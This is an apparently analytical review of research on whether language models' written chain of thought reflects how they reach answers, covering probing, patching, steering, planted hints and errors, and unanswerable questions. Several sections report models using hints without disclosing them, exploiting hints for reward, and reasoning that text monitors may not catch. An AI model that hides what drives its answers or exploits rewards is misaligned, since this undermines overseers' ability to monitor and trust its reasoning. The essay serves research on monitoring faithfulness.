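All of this evidence comes from models' outputs. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) examines the internal states of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the 1,319 test questions of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Chain of thought helps greatly on this benchmark, so the study concerns the minority of cases in which it fails.

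The researchers ran each question twice. In the source run, the model reasoned step by step, and they saved the activations at every token. In the target run, the prompt told the model to give only the final number. They then replaced the activation vector at the last token of the target prompt with the vector from one reasoning token at the same layer, and let the model continue writing. They repeated this for every reasoning token and about half the layers.

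| Measurement (percent) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right with a direct answer | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| Questions right with chain of thought | 84.6 | 89.2 |
| Questions that at least one patch got right | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Success of single patches from verbs | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| Success of single patches from people and things | 36.1 | 39.6 |
| Success of single patches from results of calculations | 19.2 | 11.9 |
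| Success of single patches from numbers entering a calculation | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| Success of single patches from the first quarter of the reasoning | 33.6 | 36.0 |
| Success of single patches from the last quarter | 22.0 | 23.2 |

For 205 of the 211 questions on which Llama's reasoning had failed, at least one patch produced the right answer. One question asks what setting will bring an oven to 520 degrees if it reaches 468 when set to 450. The original reasoning added 4 percent instead of removing it and got 541. After a patch from the word "temperature" in that reasoning, the model divided 468 by 450, then divided 520 by the result, and answered 500.

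The success rates suggest that the patch makes the model start reasoning again, whereas Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the hidden states of failed reasoning often contain the solution. Llama's patched replies were right 62.5 percent of the time when they contained full reasoning, but only 10.8 percent of the time when they gave just a number, close to its 8.7 percent for direct answers. The best patches also came from words early in the reasoning, before the model had calculated anything. If the activations held a finished solution, the best patches would likely come from the results of the calculations, near the end.

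The number of attempts also affects how many questions are recovered. In Llama, a chain of 150 tokens gives around 2,400 patches per question, and a question counts as recovered if any one of them works. In failed runs, the median share of patches that worked was 8.1 percent. Each patch that restarts the reasoning gives the model another try, and a model that is right 85 percent of the time would probably solve most of its failures given hundreds of tries. Some successes are also probably accidental. For example, one question is about birthday candles for two boys, one of whom is 12. The right answer is 12 dollars, and the patched model wrote only "12", which could have been the boy's age.

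To control for chance successes, the researchers took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions and replaced each one with a random vector of the same length. The model still got the right answer 20.7 percent of the time, so the content of the original vectors clearly matters. But the test used an average of 650 patches per question, and about 130 of those still worked with random vectors. Unless those successes are concentrated in a few questions, random vectors would also "recover" a large share of the questions under the any-patch rule. The study doesn't report that share, which is the right comparison for the 99.5 percent.

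The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish override from the alternatives. It shows that a state from a failed chain can start a successful one, but not that the model had the answer when it failed. A stricter version would patch the state from the last token before the wrong answer and let the model write only a number.

### Steps that the answer does not depend on

Override requires that the answer follows the text. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this by introducing an error into one step, cutting off everything after it, and checking how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. If $m$ is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any other token, their measure is

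$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

A fall in $m$ from 4 to 1 gives 75, and a rise from 4 to 6 gives −50. (The researchers also divide each margin by a constant meant to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out.)

Three models were tested on 100 items from each of three tasks to measure how much their answers depended on the written reasoning steps. On school mathematics, the dependence was heavy, with scores of 96 to 97 for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, which asks for deductions about invented creatures, the scores were 84.3 for DeepSeek, 20.6 for Llama and −52.5 for Gemma. Gemma got 99 percent of these questions right, but it preferred the right answer more strongly when its reasoning was damaged.

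Ye and colleagues think that Gemma had computed its answer in advance and that the written steps distracted it. If so, this is a mild form of override, too weak to change the answers. But their sample error for this task changes "every" to "no", which could push a model towards "false". If "false" was the right answer to many of the items, the preference for the right answer would rise for that trivial reason.

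They also found that the effect of an error peaked late in the chain, typically 70 to 85 percent of the way through, and then dropped. They call this point the *reasoning horizon* and suggest that later steps contribute little. They acknowledge that, because they cut off all the steps after the error, a small effect late in the chain may only mean that the earlier steps were already enough.

The probes in this study were correlational. On PrOntoQA, a probe for the final answer was about 92 percent accurate in all three models, but the effect of damaging the reasoning ranged from −52.5 to 84.3. The probe's accuracy was therefore no guide to how much a model relied on its written reasoning.

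The study's main claim about unused information comes from the third task, in which the model gets a row of nested brackets and has to name the next closing bracket. A probe on Gemma's activations predicted the number of open brackets with 82.0 percent accuracy, but Gemma got none of the answers right. Ye and colleagues call this a "mapping gap" between what the model represents and what it outputs.

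This evidence is weak, because the model writes the number of open brackets at each step ("Seen [, depth 1") and the probe read the activations at the end of those steps, so it may have detected only the number just written. The correct answer also depends on which kind of bracket is still open, and a count doesn't contain that. The score of exactly zero is suspicious too, since guessing among a few kinds of bracket should sometimes succeed. Gemma may have been writing its answers in a form that the scoring didn't accept. A probe for the kind of bracket that has to close next would have tested the claim properly.

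## Answers and hints that the written reasoning leaves out

In most studies of unfaithful reasoning, the model bases its answer on a hint or an early guess but doesn't mention it in the written reasoning. These cases support the hypothesis only when the model commits to a wrong answer early and later correct reasoning can't change it.

### Planted hints

The basic experiment adds a hint to a multiple-choice question and compares the model's answer with the one it gives without the hint. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Turpin and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they biased the prompts by, for instance, attributing an answer to an expert or arranging the answers in the worked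 examples in a pattern. The bias systematically shifted the models' answers, but their explanations never mentioned it.

In 2025, Anthropic tested models trained to reason. METR, an evaluation organisation, repeated the test and describes the procedure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). The researchers kept the roughly 26 percent of questions that Claude got wrong and added one of six kinds of clue. If Claude then answered correctly, they assumed it had used the clue. In one kind of clue, the model read that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, saw the answer, and could choose whether to use it.

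According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Written reasoning that left the hint out was longer than reasoning that mentioned it. A model trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. But METR points out that some of the answers credited to a hint may have been lucky guesses, because a second attempt at a multiple-choice question can succeed without any hint.

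Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29 percent of the runs that included a hint. When a hint changed their answer, models acknowledged it between 39.7 percent (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the time. They were least likely to acknowledge hints that presented an answer as their own earlier choice (35.5 percent).

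These rates depend on how the text is classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rate varied by 12.9 points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final replies. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress what they recognise internally, but a short final reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

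### Hints that act through the text

A chain of thought that omits a hint can still carry its influence. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated the two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the same with the hint added. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the direct and indirect effects are

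$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added and the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out and the original reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote when it had the hint. As an invented example, suppose the probability starts at 0.10 and rises to 0.40 with the hint alone and to 0.35 with the replaced reasoning alone. The direct effect is then 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.25.

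In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a hint attributed to a Stanford professor had a significant indirect effect on every task. The hint changed the reasoning text, which changed the answer, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. When the prompt gave the answer in metadata, the direct effect, which bypasses the reasoning text, was generally larger. But if the swapped reasoning states its own conclusion, the model may copy that conclusion, which would produce a large indirect effect even if the answer didn't depend on the steps.

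Zaman and Srivastava also argue that much omission is just incompleteness, because a model given more attempts will eventually mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 0.9. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13 percent of attempts would have about the same chance, since $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. The result shows that the omission varies between attempts, not that longer explanations would be more complete.

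### Answers decoded before the reasoning begins

A model can also settle on an answer before it writes anything, even if it doesn't open with that answer as the car wash reply did with "Walk". Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested for this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* by probing five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models on four kinds of yes/no question. They took activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Let's think step by step", and subtracted the average for runs that ended in "no" from the average for runs that ended in "yes". The probe scores a new question by how closely its activation points in the resulting direction.

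The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. For the last two columns, the researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with either an ellipsis or a version that GPT-5 had edited to imply the wrong answer.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUROC | Answers changed by removing reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
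| Spotting anachronisms | 75.2% | 87.0% | 1.000 | 6% | 78% |
| Ordering objects by logic | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 | 10% | 36% |
| Judging social behaviour | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0.998 | 0% | 14% |
| Plausibility of sports claims | 79.6% | 87.0% | 0.961 | 10% | 42% |

The probe predicts the answer the model will give, right or wrong, so its score doesn't measure a probe-output gap. High scores on three of the tasks do show that the final answer was largely readable before the reasoning started. Logic was the exception in all five models, and it was also the task on which reasoning tended to help most.

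In the anachronism results, reasoning seems to add 12 points even though the answer is readable before the model reasons. Most of this gain probably came from the examples in the prompt rather than the reasoning the model wrote. The prompt for the reasoning runs contained worked examples with reasoning, while the prompt for direct answers gave only the answers. Removing the model's own reasoning but keeping the worked examples changed only 6 percent of its right answers.

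### Steering the early answer

Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the activations at every token the model generated, to push the model towards the opposite answer. This often flipped the answer. Strong pushes in random directions also flipped up to about half of the answers, as expected if the model was reduced to guessing, but the probe's direction was more effective in every case. The difference was largest in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B.

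They describe two ways in which the written reasoning fails when steering produces a wrong answer:

- *Confabulation*, in which the model invents a premise that supports the answer. One question asks whether a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw is plausible. Steered towards "yes", the model wrote that Messi is a basketball player.
- *Non-entailment*, in which the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Told that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, a steered model repeated this and then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest.

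In a random sample of 200 steered replies, a language model labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as having both false premises and an unsupported conclusion. Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation requires intact reasoning, because the model has to choose falsehoods that fit the answer. Their argument is fair for the 47 replies, but the 108 with both faults suggest that steering often damaged the reasoning as a whole.

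Non-entailment would support the hypothesis, because the model writes correct reasoning and then doesn't follow it. But the researchers kept steering through the final answer, so they may have set the answer token directly instead of creating a commitment that the reasoning couldn't change. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final phrase. Steering also barely changed the answers of GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model they tried, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9.

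The models often abandoned their early answers when they read reasoning that GPT-5 had edited to be wrong. On anachronisms, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.988 in all five models, yet the edited reasoning changed between 52 and 78 percent of their right answers. Reasoning could lower accuracy on some tasks in a similar way, if bad text overrides an answer that a probe can read. However, the researchers probed the models only before the reasoning, so the models may no longer have represented the right answer after reading the edited version.

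This result also shows that faithfulness can conflict with accuracy. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), compares such tests to a machine that makes a person say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then releases them just before they name the main language of Paris. If they answer "French", the answer counts as unfaithful because it contradicts what they were made to say. By this measure, the most faithful model is the one that most readily gives up a right answer when its written reasoning is wrong.

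### Easy recall and hard science questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the chain of thought in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut each chain at many points and predicted the model's eventual answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The model itself had to choose an answer immediately.
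- A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or replied that the text didn't yet point to one.

Ordinary linear probes on single tokens performed near chance. Probing worked with *attention probes*, which weigh all the tokens so far and combine the most informative ones. Other studies that probe one arbitrary token may therefore miss an answer that the model can still retrieve from elsewhere in the text.

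On MMLU-Redux, an exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the text monitor could name an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers also compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A value near 0 means they rose at about the same rate.

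| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions *performative* because the model keeps deliberating in the text without revealing that it is already confident. On a question about the term "New World Order", for example, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times, while the probe assigned more than 90 percent probability to the same answer throughout. This evidence is too weak to justify the label, because a model that checks a confident first guess would produce the same pattern. The monitor also lags by design, since it must wait until the text points to an answer.

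The checking sometimes changes the answer. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in an answer based on Python 2 rose to 90 percent as DeepSeek-R1 went through the options. At step 38, the reasoning text identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's reading moved to the right answer. Statements of doubt or sudden realisation were about twice as common per step in chains where the probe's confidence did not stay high throughout, but the researchers found no consistent order between these statements and changes in the probe's reading.

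Because the answers appear early, reasoning can be cut short. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95 percent confidence saved 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux, and stopping at 80 percent confidence saved half of them on GPQA-Diamond. Both kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. The study's headline figures are savings of up to 80 and 30 percent, so the savings depend on the threshold. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports savings of up to 55 percent in several families of reasoning models. It also reports that a stable answer often appears within a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps leave its probability unchanged.

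If stopping early hardly affects accuracy, the remaining text is mostly redundant and rarely changes whether the answer is right. The early-stopping results are therefore evidence against a large effect of the kind the hypothesis predicts, at least for free-form reasoning on these two exams.

### Detecting the influence of a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, combined planted hints with probes. They gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B questions from four benchmarks and wrote a separate hinted version for each answer option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt marking the hinted option as correct. A response counted as *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option, *aligned* if it would have chosen that option anyway, and *resistant* if it kept its original answer despite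 the hint.

Motivated and aligned responses are hard to tell apart because both end in the hinted answer. The researchers excluded chains that openly mentioned an expert or metadata hint and trained nonlinear probes on the rest. Probes applied after the reasoning separated the two groups better than GPT-5-nano did from the full text, though the margin was small for Llama. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the finished chain. For picking out motivated responses from all others before any reasoning, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

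The probes may succeed partly by detecting the model's confidence, which is likely to be higher when the hint matches the answer the model would have given anyway than when the hint changed the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not test whether the features the probes detect affect the answer. Even if they do, the main finding is that the hint influenced the answer without being disclosed in the text.

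Another of their probes predicted which option the hint named. For Qwen3-8B with expert hints on MMLU, the probe's accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell towards the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 at the end. They suggest the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. Later tokens can retrieve the hint directly from the prompt, so the drop in the middle doesn't mean the model had lost it.

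The published probes detect only which option the prompt hinted at and whether the hint changed the answer. The same data could support a much better test of the hypothesis. In some motivated responses, the hint must have changed a right answer to a wrong one. A probe trained to read the model's original answer could be applied at the end of those chains of thought. It would show whether the model still represented the right answer when it gave the hinted one.

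### Answers computed while the chain is written

Results differ for multi-step arithmetic. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. The prompt included three worked examples showing exactly how to lay out the steps, which makes it a scaffold. The models solved nearly all of the problems. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, and used different sums in the training and test problems so that the probes couldn't memorise results.

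Before Qwen2.5-7B started its reasoning, the best probe for B was right 50.5 percent of the time and the best probe for A only 17.9 percent. During the reasoning, both became almost perfect, typically a few tokens before the model wrote the value down. Eight other models showed the same pattern. When the prompt contained an equation that wasn't needed for the answer, no probe predicted its result reliably, so the model apparently didn't compute it.

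Activation patching supported the probe results. The researchers ran two problems with different numbers and copied activations from one into the other, one equation and four layers at a time. Patching the written steps could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, and the most recent relevant step mattered most. Patching the original question had little effect, but the researchers kept the written steps fixed, so the model could still read the old numbers in them. The test therefore shows that the answer comes from the latest relevant step, but it doesn't show whether the question shaped the steps.

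Kudo and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the findings of Cox and colleagues. A model can judge a sports claim from memory, but it has to work out a chain of sums. Cox and colleagues' early probes also did poorly on the logic task, where earlier steps matter as they do in the sums.

When Llama-3.2-3B gave a wrong value, the probe had often decoded the right one at an earlier token. This comes closer to showing that a model fails to use what it represents, because a model that computed the right value and then wrote a different one would be doing that. However, the evidence consists of individual examples, and a probe whose output changes from token to token will sometimes match the right digit by chance.

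### When the model needs the text

METR draws the same distinction. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad and expects it to be informative when the model needs it for the task. Anthropic's clues were so simple that a model could decipher them without writing anything. METR checked three of the six types of clue, and every model it tested immediately got the answer from each.

To make the written reasoning necessary, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and measured how much probability each model, without reasoning, gave to each clue's solution. One of the harder clues is an email exchange about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. The emails mention that the target answer is 4 more than the pasta's original length, so the answer is 15. METR attached the clues to mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole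 numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely.

METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the model couldn't solve without reasoning, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, which requires the model to mention the clue. Under METR's standard, a chain that works through the clue's arithmetic passes even if the model writes that the numbers came from a dream. By Anthropic's standard, the models remained unreliable even on hard clues.

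METR also asked OpenAI's o3 to judge from the reasoning whether a model had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3 percent of the runs with a clue and 96.2 percent of those without. It still caught about 99 percent of the runs with trivial clues that the models often didn't mention. The choice of problems may explain part of this success, because the runs with clues involved problems that the model couldn't solve and the others involved problems that it could. A correct answer to a very hard problem is suspicious if the reasoning contains no real derivation, whether or not it mentions a clue.

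By the same argument, requiring a format that leaves no room for written reasoning should matter little when the model can find the answer without writing, but should hurt its performance when it needs to write out its reasoning.

### Wrong commitments that last

*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked how strongly Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as input, favoured each option as it reasoned about multiple-choice questions. In 33.8 percent of its errors, the model committed early to the wrong option, meaning that option led by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead until the end. In the other two thirds, the wrong answer became stable only later.

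Before the reasoning began, the right option scored slightly higher on average than the wrong one (0.285 against 0.268). A quarter of the way through, the wrong option led, and it stayed ahead from then on. This sequence matches the hypothesis, but the initial advantage was so small that it would count as a guess by most standards. The analysis also covers only questions that the model got wrong, so it leaves out every case where later reasoning corrected an early mistake.

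*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when the first step of a chain pointed to a wrong answer, the final answer was usually wrong too. Hard questions could produce both errors without the first causing the second. The finding also doesn't show that the model reasoned correctly after the first step and then ignored the answer that reasoning gave.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) returns to the car wash question and tests a scaffold on it. Without a system prompt, an open-weight model committed to the wrong answer in 17 of 20 replies, both with and without extended thinking. Adding a role raised the count to 18. With the role and a mandatory version of Jo's four-step template, the model was wrong in all 20 replies in both modes. The study suggests that a required Action line locks in the answer, the opposite of what Jo found with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the model was almost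 always wrong without the template too, so the template can account for only two or three of the 20 errors. The counts don't show that the model had represented the need to bring the car.

Models appear to rarely lose an early right answer in free-form reasoning. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, stopping it at intervals to ask for an answer. Only 3.4 percent of 2,936 reasoning chains had a right answer at an early checkpoint and ended with a wrong one. These losses were concentrated at a few points. New continuations from most points with a right early answer kept it 98.0 percent of the time, but those from 12 points where the original chain later went wrong kept it only 47.9 percent of the time.

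The researchers could also make the model stop giving a right answer. At 90 points where the model had the right answer, they inserted a sentence to claim that an error had been found and propose a wrong answer. When asked to answer immediately afterwards, the model gave the right answer in 32.2 percent of cases and the proposed wrong one in 64.4 percent. Probing for the right answer at that point would show whether the model still represented it.

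## Faulty steps and unanswerable questions that models detect but do not act on

A false report of an error can make a model abandon a right answer. Other researchers have planted real errors to see whether a model notices them. Probes on small models can distinguish contexts with planted errors from clean ones almost perfectly, yet the models' replies continue as if there were no error. Similarly, reasoning models often write that a question is missing a fact and then answer it anyway. These unanswerable questions give much better evidence than the planted errors that models don't use what they detect, but a prescribed procedure mostly reduces the problem on such questions.

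### A wrong step planted in the working

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) uses 500 generated arithmetic problems with two to four steps. Each problem has a clean version, in which the earlier steps in the conversation are right, and up to three corrupted versions, in which one step has a wrong result and later steps build on it. There are 500 clean and 900 corrupted traces in total. The planted errors are a result that is one too high, a wrong operation, a wrong unit, a result ten times too large, and a percentage swapped for its complement (70 for 30).

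The researchers trained a linear probe to tell corrupted contexts from clean ones, then checked whether the same probe also predicted failure. A trace counts as a failure if the model gets the final answer wrong with the planted error and right without it. The table's figures are all AUROCs, and the last column gives the best result among uncertainty measures computed from the model's output probabilities.

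| Model | Probe detects the error | Same probe predicts failure | Output uncertainty detects the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 0.993 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

A small invented example shows how detection can be perfect and still say nothing about failure. Suppose that four clean traces all score below 0.2 and four corrupted ones score as follows:

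| Corrupted trace | Probe score | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | wrong |
| B | 0.93 | right |
| C | 0.92 | right |
| D | 0.91 | wrong |

Every corrupted trace scores above every clean one, so the AUROC for detection is 1. The AUROC for failure compares wrong and right answers among the corrupted traces only. A scores above both B and C, and D scores below both, so the wrong answer has the higher score in two of the four pairs and the AUROC is 0.5.

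This is roughly what to expect from a probe trained only to detect whether an error is present, since every corrupted trace contains one. A probe trained on failure itself might do better. The failure figures are also imprecise because each model seems to have answered only 86 problems per condition. Models without thinking got 23 to 31 percent right when the context was clean, so at most 27 problems per model could count as failures.

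It's also unclear how far the probe detects errors rather than unusual numbers. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the average of all token vectors already reached about 0.91 at the embedding layer, where each vector depends only on its own token. The model has done no arithmetic at that point, so much of the signal must come from which numbers and units appear. However, probes scored at least 0.916 on kinds of error they were not trained on, including results that were one too high. Even those off-by-one errors might be detectable from the numbers alone if the templates' round prices and percentages tend to give round results, since adding one would make those results less round.

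### Confidence scores and thinking

Goel and colleagues also asked for a confidence score along with the answer, which is a small scaffold. The scores collapsed to the two ends of the scale, and the researchers report, without figures, that answers at both ends were wrong about equally often. So asking for a score did not reveal what the probe detected. But it didn't hide anything the models would otherwise have said, because the non-thinking models never hedged in their ordinary replies either. Those replies were short, averaging 18 tokens for Qwen3-4B on corrupted traces.

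Turning on thinking in Qwen3-4B lowered its accuracy from 29.1 to 12.8 percent on clean problems and from 27.9 to 1.2 percent on corrupted ones, while the probe did about as well as before. Goel and colleagues conclude that chain of thought widens the gap. But the replies with thinking averaged only 89.5 tokens, and Qwen3 models usually think for hundreds or thousands, so a length limit probably cut off the reasoning before the model could answer.

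The probe results can't support the conclusion either. In two robustness checks, the detection scores with and without thinking are identical to three decimals, as they would be if both came from probing the same prompt before the model began thinking.

### What acting on the probe rescued and broke

The researchers then used the probe as an alarm. When it fired, they tried one of three responses, with these results on 65 corrupted traces from Qwen2.5-3B:

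| Response to the alarm | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Generate the previous step again | 21 | 16 |
| Sample four next steps and keep the one with the lowest probe score | 4 | 1 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, sampling four steps corrected 4 wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong. Some of these corrections might have happened without the probe, since a second attempt at a step sometimes succeeds. Regenerating the previous step worked best on wrong units (7 answers corrected, 1 made wrong) and did more harm than good on swapped percentages (2 corrected, 4 made wrong).

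Replacing the faulty step reduced the share of traces the error detector flagged from nearly all to between 32 and 39 percent, without a matching gain in accuracy. The planted error was therefore not the main cause of the wrong answers. The models also failed most of the problems without a planted error, and detecting errors cannot fix those failures.

The accuracy figures also weaken the claim that the models ignored the error. A model that carried a wrong value forward should get almost every corrupted problem wrong. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-4B got nearly as many right with the error as without it, which suggests that it often worked from the original question instead. Goel and colleagues claim only that the error can be decoded from the activations, which is all their evidence supports.

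### Missed hazards in clinical triage

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, looked for a similar gap in a medical safety task. They asked Qwen2.5-7B whether each of 400 patient messages contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had labelled 144 of the messages hazardous, and the model flagged 65 of these, a sensitivity of 45.1 percent. A linear probe separated hazardous from benign messages with an AUROC of 0.982.

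The researchers subtract one figure from the other and report a gap of 53 points. But sensitivity measures only the share of hazards caught at one cutoff, while AUROC covers all cutoffs and both kinds of message. On plain accuracy, the probe scored 96 percent and the model 70 percent, a gap of 26 points.

Part of the remaining gap comes from scoring. A program searched the replies for phrases such as "call your doctor", but the model was addressing a care coordinator and often recommended contacting the patient's provider. A refined version of the program raised sensitivity to 72.9 percent and cut missed hazards from 79 to 39.

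The probe's task was also easier than it looks. Half of the messages were cases written by a physician, and 66 percent of those were hazardous. The other half were real patient messages, of which 6 percent were hazardous. A classifier that only told the two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe reached 0.96 at the first layer, so vocabulary and style probably explain most of its success. Fitting and testing it on the physician's cases alone would have removed the difference in source.

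Basu and colleagues tried several methods of correcting the missed hazards. They also used a second model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through about 33,700 named medical concepts that researchers can turn up or down. The table gives the strongest result for each method, with random controls where available.

| Correction | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
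| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hazard features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direction added at layer 22 (strength 5) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direction added at layer 23 (strength 10) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random direction (strength 5) | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

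The changes to Steerling-8B did no better than random ones, and the best hazard setting was, unexpectedly, one that turned the hazard concepts off. The sparse autoencoder edit may never have taken effect, since no output changed at all, even at double strength or with random features. The method replaces a layer's activations with an imperfect reconstruction, which should alter at least a few replies.

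Only steering Qwen2.5-7B corrected more hazards than it lost, and only at high strength. At strength 1, adding the direction at layer 23 corrected 5 hazards and lost 5, while adding a random direction corrected 7 and lost 7.

Both steering directions were the average difference in activations between hazards the model caught and hazards it missed, not the direction that separates hazardous from benign messages. The experiments therefore show how hard it is to steer this model into flagging hazards, but they don't test whether it ignores the hazard signal the probe found. Apart from a version with an added safety reminder, every message came with the same prompt, so the study can't show whether a scaffold widened the gap between detecting hazards and acting on them.

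### Questions that lack a premise

A question can also be unanswerable as written. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. The model should *abstain*, meaning it should point out the missing information or ask for it instead of giving a definite dose.

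Reasoning models often point out in their chain of thought that a question is flawed, then answer it anyway. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary number from 582 school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem could be solved in 95.5 percent of its chains of thought, on average by the second step, but abstained in only 16.5 percent of its answers. s1.1-32B expressed doubt every time and abstained 16.0 percent of the time. When asked to evaluate formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b), DeepSeek-R1 always expressed doubt but abstained in only 6 percent of cases.

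These doubts would mean little if the models doubted every question. Fan and colleagues don't report how often the models questioned complete problems, but DeepSeek-R1 used words like "perhaps" and "maybe" about 4 times per reply when the problem was complete and about 45 times when a premise was missing. Its replies also grew from 1,226 to 3,246 tokens. The missing premise clearly affected the reasoning but seldom changed the final answer.

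In these cases, the model's own text often states the problem, so there is less doubt that the information is present than in the car wash question. There, the argument that a model had registered the requirement at all relied on a probe.

### Probing for answerability

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, examined the text and activations of five reasoning models. Their prompt told the models not to make assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a mathematics problem lacked information. A version of Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 still abstained on only 16.9 percent of the unanswerable problems. It invented missing information, such as a handling charge, on 27.8 percent, and on the other 55.3 percent it was still repeating itself when it reached the 10,000-token limit. Qwen3-14B abstained most often, on 54.2 percent.

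To test whether the models had recognised the flaw, the researchers interrupted the failed chains at many points and asked for an answer. More than half of the chains that never finished produced "I don't know" at one or more of these points. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The explanations were usually correct, but the request had already told the models that the problem was unanswerable, so these explanations don't show that the models had recognised this on their own.

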